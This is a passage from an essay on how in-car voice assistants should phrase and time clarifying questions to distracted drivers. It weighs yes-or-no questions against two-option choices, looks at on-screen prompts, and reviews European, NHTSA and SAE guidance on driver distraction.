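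The open question is the quickest to hear and the only one of the four that works equally well if the driver wants a third Springfield, in Massachusetts. But the driver has to work out what sort of answer the assistant can use, and an answer like "the one where my sister lives" may lead to another question.

If the assistant is 80 per cent sure of Illinois and asks a yes-or-no question, one driver in five will say no. If each "no" leads to a second question, the average is 1.2 exchanges. Offering both towns takes one exchange if one of them is right, so the yes-or-no question is better only if it takes less than five-sixths as much attention as the choice between two. If the assistant is only 50 per cent sure, the average rises to 1.5 exchanges and the limit falls to two-thirds. By this arithmetic, the assistant should ask a yes-or-no question when it is fairly sure and offer two options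 otherwise.

A busy driver may miss an announcement, so if the assistant has to choose a destination and announce it at a difficult moment, it could repeat the name of the town once the road is quiet. A correction will then add little to the trip if the car hasn't yet reached the point where the routes to the possible towns split.

Evidence on the length of a question is mixed. Across the six cars in the 2014 Utah study, drivers' load had no clear link to the number of words the system spoke. The number of facts may matter more. Each of Kousidis and colleagues' calendar entries contained five, and participants failed 6.1 per cent of the memory questions even when they had no lane change to make. The questions were true-or-false, so a guess would be right half the time, and participants may have forgotten the answer about twice as often as they got it wrong. When the choice is between two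 chargers, the assistant can ask "The nearer one or the cheaper one?" and give the distances and prices only if the driver asks for them.

### When the question moves to the screen

Showing the options on a screen can shorten what the assistant has to say. But if it asks "Which one?" and lists the two towns only on the display, the driver has to look away from the road to answer, which is probably more dangerous than the mental effort of following a longer spoken question.

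A screen is more useful for reminding the driver of a question after an interruption, because the words stay visible until the driver has time to read them. *Souffleur* points out that a full transcript contains the necessary cues but helps only someone who reads all of it, while the last few utterances may contain too little. For a driver, "Springfield: IL or MO?" in large letters would be enough. The assistant should still say both options aloud, so that the driver can answer without looking, and save anything longer until the car has stopped.

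### Official guidance

Existing guidelines support some of these ideas, but most of them deal with screens and buttons. The European Statement of Principles, a 2008 European Commission recommendation that doesn't bind carmakers, says that drivers should be able to control the pace of an interaction and that a system should not demand time-critical responses. It also says that drivers should be able to resume an interrupted sequence where it stopped or at another logical point. Applied to speech, these principles would rule out an assistant that cancels a request because the driver took ten seconds to answer, or one that starts over after every interruption.

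In the United States, NHTSA's 2013 guidelines on driver distraction cover tasks that drivers do by looking and touching. The agency planned to add guidelines for voice systems but still hasn't issued any. The 2013 guidelines are voluntary, so even an assistant that shows its question on the screen doesn't have to meet their limits on glances.

J2988, a document from the engineering society SAE International, covers speech input and audible output in vehicles. It dates from 2015, when most in-car systems still expected fixed commands. Designers then had little reason to consider the problems raised by an assistant that postpones its own questions, such as how long it may keep a request open and whether it has to tell the driver that it is waiting.
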